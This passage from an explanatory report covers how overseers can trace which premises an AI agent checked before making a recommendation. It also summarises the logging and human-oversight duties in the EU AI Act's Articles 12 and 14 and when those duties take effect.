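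The checker in the first section's example left 2 defective entries among the 88 it did not flag. If a decision rests on ten of those 88, chosen at random, the chance that at least one is defective is about 22%. The overseer should therefore see which premises the agent checked, how and when, because "No retraction found on Monday" is a reason for some confidence in E1, while the absence of a flag could mean that nobody looked.

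### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

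These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Whether the hospital's agent would count as high-risk depends on its exact purpose, for example whether it qualifies as a medical device.

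Article 14 gives a stronger reason than Article 12 to show overseers what a recommendation rests on, since a complete but unreadable log might satisfy Article 12. Neither article requires a dependency graph, a notice about weak premises or a tamper-evident log. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. An agent's memory can easily last longer, so by the time someone questions E4, the hospital may have deleted the log showing where it came from.
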